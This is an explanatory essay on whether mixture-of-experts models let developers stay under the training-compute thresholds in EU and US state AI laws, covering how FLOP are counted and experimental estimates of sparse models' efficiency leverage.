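# Whether sparsity is a loophole in compute-based AI governance

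## What compute thresholds and mixture-of-experts models are

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies extra requirements to an AI model or its developer. The European Union has applied one since August 2025 and California since January 2026; New York and Illinois will follow on January 1, 2027. A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that processes each piece of its input with only some of its parameters, the numbers set during training. It therefore performs far fewer operations on each piece than a conventional network of the same size. Critics of compute thresholds see this as a loophole, because a developer can build a capable model this way and stay under the threshold. Defenders answer that the threshold only has to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

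### Training compute

Training a language model means running text through it and adjusting its parameters so that its predictions improve. Almost all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. These calculations are called floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of them used to train it. Chip makers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total. Because training totals are so large, they are usually written as powers of ten. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10^25 FLOP.

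Regulators use training compute because they take it as a rough sign of how sophisticated a model is, according to *Beyond FLOPs*, a critical survey by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath. It is also practical to use because, as the European Commission points out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it combines model size and the amount of training data into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. But the Commission concedes, as critics argue, that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

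### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can challenge this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Like all providers of general-purpose models, they must also produce technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

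European guidelines set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help determine whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model meets the criterion if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even below 10^23 FLOP.

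The American states set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Foundation models are broadly trained, general in output, and adaptable to many tasks.

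California's requirements for a frontier developer depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, including facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that took in more than $500 million in the preceding year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer." It must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments in its transparency reports, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50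 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Under this scheme, a company with high revenue is not a frontier developer, large or otherwise, unless it has started training a model meant to pass 10^26 operations. The compute threshold alone therefore determines which companies are covered. The legislature allowed for changes to the threshold by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether the definitions need an update.

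Many summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act describe a version that will never apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026 she signed an amendment that rewrote it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original used the cost of training compute to define who was covered. When the governor first signed, lawmakers had already agreed to replace that test with a $500 million revenue requirement, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's 10^26 definition and revenue tier. It has no compute-cost condition, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Rosenthal-Larrea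 and Finn list a $100 million one for New York.

The duties are also close to California's. The two notable differences are that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it at least every two years. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the office had opened registration by mid-November 2026.

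Illinois was the third state to use this definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, they must also have a published risk framework and hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, so the Illinois law will add to the obligations that come with crossing 10^26.

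The 10^26 threshold appeared earlier in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which used it provisionally for general models and set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Trump administration rescinded the order. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also describe a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in effect since January 2025. It prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems above 10^25 FLOP (10^24 for mainly biological data) and requires notice of others above 10^23. The rule plays little part in the loophole dispute because it restricts investors and puts no safety duties on a model's developer.

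### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that change the vector. A typical layer has an attention part, where the token's vector takes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each vector separately. In a dense model, the feed-forward part is one network, and every token goes through all of it.

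A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that one network with many smaller ones side by side, the experts, and adds a small component called the router. Take a layer with 128 experts that uses eight for each token. When a token arrives, the router multiplies its vector by a small matrix and obtains 128 scores, one for each expert. The layer keeps the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 120 do no arithmetic for this token at all. Each of the eight transforms the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores:

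y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here x is the token's input vector, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, g₁ to g₈ are weights derived from the router's scores, and y is the output passed to the next layer, where another router scores another set of experts. The next token in the text may well go to a different set of eight experts.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together. Developers usually add a mechanism that spreads tokens across the experts, because otherwise a few experts can receive most of the tokens while the rest learn very little.

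An expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a block inside one layer. It cannot produce text by itself, and nobody assigns it a subject. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe the design as routing inputs to smaller expert models, which might wrongly suggest a panel of specialists, each able to work alone.

Three quantities describe a mixture-of-experts model. Its total parameters are all the parameters it stores, including those of every expert. Its active parameters are the ones that process a given token, which are those in the chosen experts, the attention layers and anything else every token passes through. Its activation ratio is the share of experts used for each token. A model that uses 8 of its 128 experts has a ratio of one in sixteen, and a lower ratio means a sparser model. The active share of the parameters is normally somewhat higher than the activation ratio, because the parameters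 outside the experts process every token.

In the argument about thresholds, a "sparse" model is a mixture-of-experts model. The word has other uses in machine learning. For example, it can also describe a network that had parameters deleted after training.

### From parameters and tokens to operations

A short formula converts these quantities into training compute. Most of a model's parameters are entries in matrices, and most of its arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by those matrices. To do this, the computer multiplies each parameter by one entry of the vector and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. These matrix multiplications make up most of the forward pass, the computation that produces the model's prediction.

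Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the prediction error depends on each parameter. This takes two calculations at every matrix. The first shows how the error depends on the matrix's input vector, which the previous layer needs to continue the backward pass. The second shows how the error depends on the matrix's own parameters, which training uses to adjust them. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter.

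Forward and backward together come to 6 operations per parameter for every token, and over a whole training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that pass through the model in training, counting repeats. The formula leaves some things out. The largest is usually the step in attention that compares tokens with one another, which involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. For passages of moderate length this adds little. The official counting rules have details of their own, but the formula gives the right order of magnitude for a standard training run.

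The formula also helps explain the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission describes as roughly the compute needed to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. For N equal to one billion, the formula puts that amount at about 17 trillion tokens.

For a sparse model, N has to be the number of active parameters. An expert outside the chosen eight does no forward multiplication for the token, and because its parameters did not affect the output, the backward pass has nothing to calculate for them either. All 6 operations per parameter therefore drop out. Counting expert by expert gives the same total. If tokens are spread evenly, each of the 128 experts handles one sixteenth of them, which takes exactly as much compute as eight experts handling every token. Over the whole run all 128 still learn, each from its own portion of the data. The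 router adds a little arithmetic, but its matrix is tiny next to the experts.

Two hypothetical models each have 400 billion total parameters and are trained on 15 trillion tokens. One is dense. The other has 16 billion parameters that every token uses and 384 billion in experts, which have an activation ratio of one in sixteen. Each token therefore uses 24 billion expert parameters, for a total of 40 billion active parameters.

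| | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 400 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Above the EU's 10^25 line? | Yes | No |

The dense model passes 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through its training. The sparse model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach it. Both models end up well above the 10^23 threshold and far below the American states' threshold of 10^26, so sparsity changes the outcome here only under European law.

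The two models in the table take up the same storage, but the dense one should normally be more capable after the same training data because it applies ten times as many parameters to each token. The sparse model should in turn beat a dense model of 40 billion parameters, which would need the same 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the sparse model's experts can together hold more than the smaller network can. How much of the tenfold gap in compute is a real saving depends on where the sparse model's capability falls between those of the two dense models.

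## The loophole argument, and which operations the rules count

Written out in full, the charge that sparsity is a loophole in compute thresholds has five premises:

1. The rules count only operations that the developer performs in training.
2. A sparse model needs fewer of those operations than a dense model of the same capability.
3. The saving is large enough to bring real models under a threshold that equally capable dense models would cross.
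4. Developers would choose sparse designs for that reason.
5. Nothing else in the law applies the extra duties to such models.

Without premise 4, the argument's conclusion is that the rules have a gap in coverage, which lets capable models escape the extra duties whatever their developers intended. Premise 4 adds the accusation that developers escape the duties on purpose, which a critic would have to prove separately.

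### Critics and defenders

The argument combines points from different critics. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the most general version. Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote that loosely specified FLOP thresholds contain "many loopholes that are easy to exploit". Her clearest example came from President Biden's executive order, which set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could keep biological data just under half of the training set and face the general threshold instead. Hooker also argued that a new architecture can make a threshold irrelevant by changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces. She credited mixture-of-experts models with large efficiency gains, but discussed them mainly as a measurement problem, because the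 rules of the time did not explain how to count their compute.

Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on Hooker's essay, comes closest to premise 4. It warned that thresholds could give developers a reason to hold down training compute and raise performance by other means, but it names no company that had done so. Cohere builds language models, so it has a stake in where the thresholds are set.

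Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list mixture-of-experts models among several designs that cut the number of operations, and they expect FLOP-based rules to steer developers toward such designs. They are less concerned about evasion than about lawmakers influencing technology by accident. The lawyers think governments that want models to use less compute, perhaps to save energy, should pursue that aim openly. They also imagine a developer that trains a conventional model right up to the threshold and then stops, leaving it more error-prone than if training had continued.

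That last scenario is the easiest for defenders to answer, because a developer that avoids the threshold this way ends up with a worse model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count this among the metric's main attractions. A company could deliberately score badly on a particular benchmark and lose little real capability, but it cannot train with much less compute and expect the same model. They answer the objection that methods keep getting more efficient by calling this "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts". They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the thresholds.

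The reply is weaker against sparsity than against early stopping. Heim and Koessler's claim holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", so it does not cover the change critics have in mind, from a dense architecture to a sparse one. Developers may well make this change for the sake of progress, but that does not bring the resulting model back under the rule.

Heim later conceded part of the point about incentives in a study he wrote with three co-authors for the European Commission's in-house research service, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). They still describe compute as resistant to circumvention, but now only "under the current training paradigm". They also warn that thresholds create "selective pressure" toward compute-efficient methods, and that any definition of what to count rewards architectures that technically comply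 with it while defeating its purpose. However, they note that AI companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to reduce compute. A developer that uses the savings from sparsity this way moves back toward the threshold.

### What makes something a loophole

A loophole can be defined here as a lawful choice that keeps a model outside a rule's extra duties even though the model has the property the rule was meant to catch. In the EU, that property is "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this bar to rise as the best models improve. A sparse model that matches the leading dense model of two years ago may therefore fall below 10^25 FLOP without exploiting a loophole. To show that a loophole exists, critics need examples of sparse models that fall below the threshold but are near the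 frontier when released.

Three other problems resemble a loophole and are often called one. The first is that training compute is an imperfect proxy, as the Commission itself says. Any proxy errs in both directions, and some of its errors burden developers of harmless models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how this proxy has been getting worse. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data, made up 90–99% of all training compute, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, which the rules often leave out. An error of this kind is a loophole only if a developer can cause it by choosing a design that lowers the measured compute and keeps the capability.

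Technical progress is harder to separate from a loophole. Progress means that developers get more out of 10^25 FLOP this year than they did last year. A loophole exists when a developer can choose, at one time, between two equally capable designs that fall on different sides of the threshold. Sparsity can be either. As long as dense and sparse designs are both serious options for a leading model, the choice between them can decide whether the duties apply. Once every leading developer builds sparse models anyway, the threshold is just out of date, and regulators could restore coverage by lowering it. If they lowered it while many developers still used dense designs, they would also catch dense models weaker than the ones they meant to cover.

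False reporting is the easiest to distinguish in principle, since it breaks the law. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 9 × 10^24 has lied about a model that the rule covers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. This is a real weakness, but better checks would not address sparsity, because the developer of a sparse model can truthfully report a low figure. Better checks might even produce false alarms, since Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and an efficient sparse model could fit that description even if its developer reported accurately.

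*Beyond Training* (2026) instead identifies inference, the running of a finished model, as the clearest loophole, because extra computation at that stage can make a model more capable and none of the existing thresholds counts it. A legislature could add those operations to the total, since the computer does perform them. The operations that a sparse model saves are never performed, so a rule could include them only by counting computation that didn't happen.

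### Three developers with the same model

The definition leaves out motive. To see why, suppose three companies each build the hypothetical sparse model from the previous section, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Suppose also that it is as capable as the best dense models, all of which took more than 10^25 FLOP. Company A chose the design because it makes the model cheap to run for customers. Company B chose it to stay out of the EU's systemic-risk rules. Company C chose it for both reasons.

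The law treats all three alike. Each company's truthful count is the same, and none has to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on compute alone until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators. The Commission could designate any of the three models as posing systemic risk because of its capability or impact, whatever its designers intended. Their intentions would also make no difference to anyone harmed by the model. If the rules have a gap, it applies to Company A's model as much as to Company B's.

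The companies are not equally to blame. Company A has done nothing that a critic of evasion could object to, while Company B set out to defeat the purpose of the rule. Company C's case depends on what it would have built if there had been no threshold. If it would have built a dense model, the threshold changed its decision, which is the steering that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry about. The legal advantage was incidental if it would have built the same sparse model anyway. A company's reason for choosing sparsity also affects what a new rule would achieve. If regulators stopped giving sparse models any advantage in the count, Company B would lose its reason for the design, but Company A would still have its lower running costs and would probably change nothing.

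Premise 4 therefore matters for assigning blame and predicting how developers will react. Whether the rules cover a model depends on the other premises. If sparse models turn out weaker than the example assumes, premise 2 fails and there is less capability for the rules to cover. If the saving is too small to bring a leading model under the threshold, premise 3 fails and the duties apply as usual. If the Commission designates the model, premise 5 fails, but the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision, rather than when the model crosses the threshold. Premise 5 is much stronger in California, where the compute threshold alone determines which companies the law covers.

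### How the Commission counts operations

Only premise 1 can be settled by reading the rules. The most detailed are in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider has to add up all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used outside the main training run. If the provider generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it has to count the operations behind all 100. It can leave out compute for safety evaluations, for failed experiments from which only its researchers learned something, and for training a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach the new one. The rules therefore count only operations that were actually performed, and they exclude some of those.

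The annex offers two ways to reach the total. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (and not, as in the earlier formula, the number of parameters), L is the time they run in seconds, H is their theoretical peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilization, the share of that peak which they achieve on average. In one of its own examples the Commission uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, for Nvidia's H100 chip, and a utilization of 50%. With those values, 2,000 chips would need about 42 days to train the hypothetical sparse model:

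2,000 × 3.64 million seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model of the same total size would need about 421 days on the same chips. The formula needs no adjustment for sparsity, because the chips have less arithmetic to do, so they finish sooner and L is smaller. Counting all of the sparse model's parameters would put its total at 3.6 × 10^25, which the chips could have reached in 42 days only by running at five times their theoretical peak.

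Erben and colleagues put the usual utilization for language models at 20% to 60%, so a careless guess can throw the result off by a factor of up to three. Sparse training may also leave chips idle while tokens are sent to experts on other chips. The run then takes longer at lower utilization, and the two effects cancel as long as the developer measures utilization for that run instead of reusing a value from a dense one.

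The second approach, based on the model's architecture, multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, where a pass includes both the forward and backward computation. For a sparse model, this again gives the figure based on active parameters.

The annex also includes a shortcut, offered only for "some dense" large language models: C ≈ 6 × P × D, in which P is the *total* number of parameters. Applying it to the hypothetical sparse model would wrongly give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. The annex has no corresponding shortcut for mixture-of-experts models, so their developers have to count the operations actually performed. Erben and colleagues make explicit what the annex implies, that the parameter term for a mixture-of-experts model should include only active parameters.

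Providers can use any estimation method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A model reported at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Such differences could decide close cases for both dense and sparse models, but they are small compared with the tenfold difference between the hypothetical model's total and active parameters. If that model's developer reported 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be at most 4.7 × 10^24 within the 30% margin.

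The Commission did close off another possible way to lower the count. Developers often store numbers in shorter formats during training, which lets a chip perform more operations per second. Under the guidelines, every operation counts the same regardless of format, so shorter formats save time and money without lowering the total, whereas sparsity does lower it. The Commission also tells providers to estimate their training compute before the main run begins, so a company could see the effect of sparsity in advance and plan to land under the threshold.

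The American statutes also refer to the operations used in training, so idle experts add nothing to the count there either.

### Whether to count every expert

A year before the guidelines, Hooker asked whether the total should include the compute used to train every expert, or only the experts active when the model is in use. She recommended including every expert, because the finished model's performance depends on all of them. Her recommendation doesn't change the total for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, whose experts train together from the start.

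With tokens spread evenly, as in the previous section, counting every expert gives the active-parameter figure. A short sum shows that this holds for any spread. Take one layer with E experts of p parameters each, and let the router send every token to k of them. Over a training run of D tokens, the first expert receives D₁ tokens, the second D₂, and so on. Since each token goes to k experts, these numbers add up to k × D. Training an expert takes 6 operations per parameter for each token it receives, so all the experts in the layer together take:

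6pD₁ + 6pD₂ + … + 6pD_E = 6p × (k × D) = 6 × (k × p) × D

The left side is the full count across all experts that Hooker asks for. On the right, k × p is the active-parameter count, the number of expert parameters that a single token uses. The two sides are equal even if the router heavily favors some experts, because only the sum of the token counts matters.

Her other option, counting only the experts in use, would produce a much lower figure. Training the hypothetical model took 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP for the parameters that every token uses and 2.16 × 10^24 for the experts. If tokens were spread evenly, the experts that process any one token received one sixteenth of the expert training. Counting only that sixteenth of the expert training would leave out more than half of all the operations performed. It would also be arbitrary, since the next token uses different experts.

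| What the count includes | Result for the hypothetical model | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the experts that one token uses, plus shared parameters | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Training of all experts, plus shared parameters | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Every token charged for all parameters | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

Hooker recommends the count in the middle row, which the Commission's methods also produce. This recommendation guards against an undercount that no regulator has adopted. The last row counts total parameters, which is a different proposal and has to be justified separately.

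Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "expert". Cohere's primer describes mixtures of experts as combinations of independently trained models. It says regulators might overstate the risk if they add up the compute of all the parts, and might understate it if they look at each part alone. This dilemma is real for models that were trained separately and then joined, but not for experts that were trained together, because adding up their compute simply gives the compute used to train one network.

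Industry guidance treats the ordinary case as unproblematic. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, mentions mixture-of-experts models only to say that developers may ignore the router's arithmetic, as long as all such approximations together change the total by less than 5%. The hypothetical model's routers would fall far below that limit. If each token's vector has 5,000 entries and each of 60 layers has 128 experts, the routers hold about 38 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model's 40 billion active parameters.

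### Experts and models with separate histories

Hooker's principle matters when the parts of a model were trained separately. She mentions hybrid methods in which a developer trains several specialized models, turns parts of them into experts, averages some of their other parameters and adds a router. The final joint training may be short, and counting only that stage would then miss most of the training compute.

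Suppose a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, combines them into one mixture-of-experts model and trains the result with another 10^24. Each step stays below the EU threshold, but the total is 2.1 × 10^25. The Commission requires the developer to count the total, because its guidelines include the compute behind any existing weights that a developer merges or builds into a new model. The Frontier Model Forum also counts the total when a developer combines independently trained models and then trains the result further.

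Erben and colleagues recommend a more lenient rule for this case. They would count only the largest of the original models, because they think combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but they see no sign that the practice will become common and suggest revisiting the rule if it does. Their position is a little odd, because they would add up the training compute of models merged by averaging their weights. If the combined model were clearly stronger than its parts, their rule for experts would create a true loophole, which the Commission's stricter rule avoids.

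Developers often start such specialized models from copies of one base model, whose training should be counted only once. If training the base took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and further training took 0.5 × 10^24 for each of ten copies, the total is 6.5 × 10^24. Joint training with another 10^24 brings it to 7.5 × 10^24, still under the threshold. Counting the base ten times would put the total over the threshold by including operations the developer never performed.

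An ensemble is a looser combination in which the models stay separate, and a program merges their answers or picks the best one when a user asks a question.

| Case | Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts trained together | Operations performed | Operations performed | Operations performed |
| Separately trained models joined as experts, then trained further | Sum of all training | Sum of all training | Largest original model |
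| Ensemble of models never trained together | No specific rule in the annex | Each model separately | Each model separately |

Applying Hooker's principle more widely, to ensembles, would change the outcome, since ten models at 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 2 × 10^25 together. She leaves the question open, but warns that counting only a single model may understate the risk because ensembles are known to outperform their members. Erben and colleagues answer that an ensemble is unlikely to reach high-impact capabilities if none of its members has them. An ensemble would also be an expensive way around the threshold. One that compares the answers of all ten models has to run all ten for every question, whereas a mixture-of-experts model saves its developer money each time someone uses it.

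## How much training compute sparsity saves at equal capability

Premises 2 and 3 of the loophole argument depend on a ratio that researchers can estimate by experiment. Efficiency leverage is the training compute a dense model needs divided by what a sparse model needs to reach the same loss:

efficiency leverage = C_dense / C_sparse

A sparse model with a leverage of 2 takes half as much compute to train as a dense model of equal capability. The compute needed to train that dense model is the sparse model's dense-equivalent compute, calculated by multiplying the sparse model's training compute by its leverage.

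Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. A loss of 1.5 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 22%. Researchers use loss as a proxy for capability because it falls smoothly as compute grows, which lets them fit curves to it.

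### The Ant Group experiments

The most direct measurements come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that builds sparse models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they increased the router's pool from 2 experts to 256 while keeping the arithmetic per token constant. Each token went through two experts that the router chose from this pool and one expert shared by all tokens.

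At every compute budget tested, loss fell as the pool grew, and the sparsest models, with an activation ratio of 0.8%, did best. The researchers then fitted a curve of loss against compute for each design and compared it with the dense curve. Leverage rose as the activation ratio fell. It also rose with compute, so a given sparse design saved a larger share of compute in a large run than in a small one.

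The paper tested these results on a larger pair of models. The sparse one had 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active parameters, and the dense one had 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same 1 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, the sparse run took about 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense run about 3.7 × 10^22, or 7.2 times as much. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The paper is inconsistent about which was lower, since its introduction reports a lower loss for the sparse model but its detailed results describe that model as "nearly" matching the dense one.

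Training on 1 trillion tokens doesn't seem to have favored the sparse model. According to the study's own formulas for dividing compute between model size and data, that was about three times the ideal amount for the dense run and about four times the ideal for the sparse one. But the sparse model needed much more storage, because it had nearly three times as many total parameters as the dense model it matched.

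### The fitted law

Tian and colleagues condensed their results into one formula:

EL = Â^(a + d × log C + β × log G + γ × (log G)²)

EL is the efficiency leverage and C is training compute. Â is the activation ratio plus a constant, 0.0163, which makes the gains level off when a model is already very sparse. (The full formula has another constant, but its fitted value is so large that it has no practical effect.) G is the granularity, which is twice the length of a token's vector divided by the width of an expert's inner layer, so a higher G means smaller experts.

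The fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. The exponent is negative for sparse models and Â is less than one, so a smaller activation ratio gives higher leverage. More compute makes the exponent more negative, which raises the leverage further. The two terms with G imply a best expert size, and splitting experts into smaller ones than that lowers the leverage.

Two details need checking before anyone calculates with this formula. The paper's text calls d "a positive constant", but its table gives the negative value above. The table must be right, because with a positive d the formula would make sparse models thousands of times *less* efficient than dense ones. The paper also doesn't state which logarithms it uses. Base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity reproduce its main prediction, a leverage of just over 7 at 10^22 FLOP with one in 32 experts active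 and a granularity of 12:

exponent = 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 − 0.117 × 3.585 + 0.0167 × 3.585² ≈ −0.65

EL = (0.0313 + 0.0163)^(−0.65) ≈ 7.2

With the same logarithm bases, the predicted best granularity is about 11, close to the 12 found in the experiments. Using a natural logarithm for compute would put the predicted leverage in the thousands.

With the bases settled, the formula gives these leverages for a granularity of 12:

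| Share of experts active | At 10^20 FLOP | At 10^22 FLOP | At 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 16 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| 1 in 32 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 14.5 |

The main experiments stopped at 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so they cover only the 10^20 column. The large pair of models supports one value in the 10^22 column. The last column, which matters most for the EU threshold, extrapolates to more than 16,000 times that limit. A small error in how fast leverage grows would compound over that range.

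Theory also gives a reason for caution. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proved limits on the worst-case error of a simplified class of sparse models. These limits shrink with active parameters at the same rate as the limits for dense models shrink with total parameters. If real models behaved that way, sparsity would give a roughly constant advantage instead of a growing one. The proof doesn't contradict the Ant Group measurements, because real models can do better than a worst-case limit, but it gives no assurance that the trend continues to 10^25 FLOP.

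### Other measurements

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) fits one formula to more than 280 dense and sparse models with up to 5 billion total parameters. In the sparse models, each token uses one expert. At 10^22 FLOP, the fitted coefficients imply a leverage of about 2 with 8 experts and about 3.4 with 32. The 32-expert figure is less than half what the Ant Group formula gives at the same activation ratio and compute.

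Expert size probably explains most of this difference. Ludziejewski and colleagues used experts as large as a dense model's whole feed-forward network, and they expected smaller ones to do better. Putting their expert size into the Ant Group formula lowers its prediction from 7.2 to about 3.1, although experts that large are outside the range that Tian and colleagues tested. In both studies, leverage grows with compute. For 32 experts, the joint formula gives about 2.9 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.4 at 10^22. Extending it to 10^25, which is just as speculative here, gives about 4.5 for 32 experts and about 2.5 for 8.

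*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports a narrower measurement, from small experiments run to choose the model's design. The experiments, at around 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, kept eight routed experts active and varied the total number. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model that used one in 48 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one that used one in 8, 1.39 times less than one that used one in 16, and 1.15 times less than one that used one in 32. The Ant Group formula gives roughly 2, 1.5 and 1.1 for the same comparisons, which is reasonably close given that the two companies used different data and training methods.

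These experiments had no dense baseline, so the factor of 1.69 is relative to the one-in-8 model and is not an efficiency leverage. Calculating the leverage also requires an estimate of the one-in-8 model's leverage over a dense model. At that scale, the joint formula suggests about 1.8 and the Ant Group formula about 2.8. Multiplying these estimates by 1.69 gives a leverage of about 3 to 5 for the one-in-48 design.

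*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a more recent study from Amazon, supports the main trend at larger sizes. Sarkar, Tang and Zha fitted their formula to sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed number of operations, predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the sparsest designs in their range, which had only 1.5% of their parameters active. They did not report leverage over dense models in the form Tian and colleagues use, but their result makes it unlikely that the gain from extra sparsity runs out at the levels the smaller studies tested.

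### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds constant. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments at the Chinese technology company Tencent and concluded that very sparse models are not the best performers. Their formula puts the ideal active share at 43% of parameters for a model with 20 billion in total, and at 20% for one with 1 trillion. Their result differs from those of the other studies because they held total size constant and let compute vary. A model with 43% of its parameters active performs more than eight times as many operations per token as an equally large model with 5% active, so it should be better. When they took efficiency into account, their recommended share fell to between 5% and 9%. For a compute threshold, models should be compared at equal compute,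 where sparser ones perform better.

The amount of training data can also bias the comparison. Sparse models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than dense models trained with the same compute. In the joint formula, the ideal dense model at 10^22 FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the ideal 32-expert model has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens. If both trained on the same small dataset, the sparse model would be undertrained. Tian and colleagues think this is why Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the advantage of sparse models fades above a certain size.

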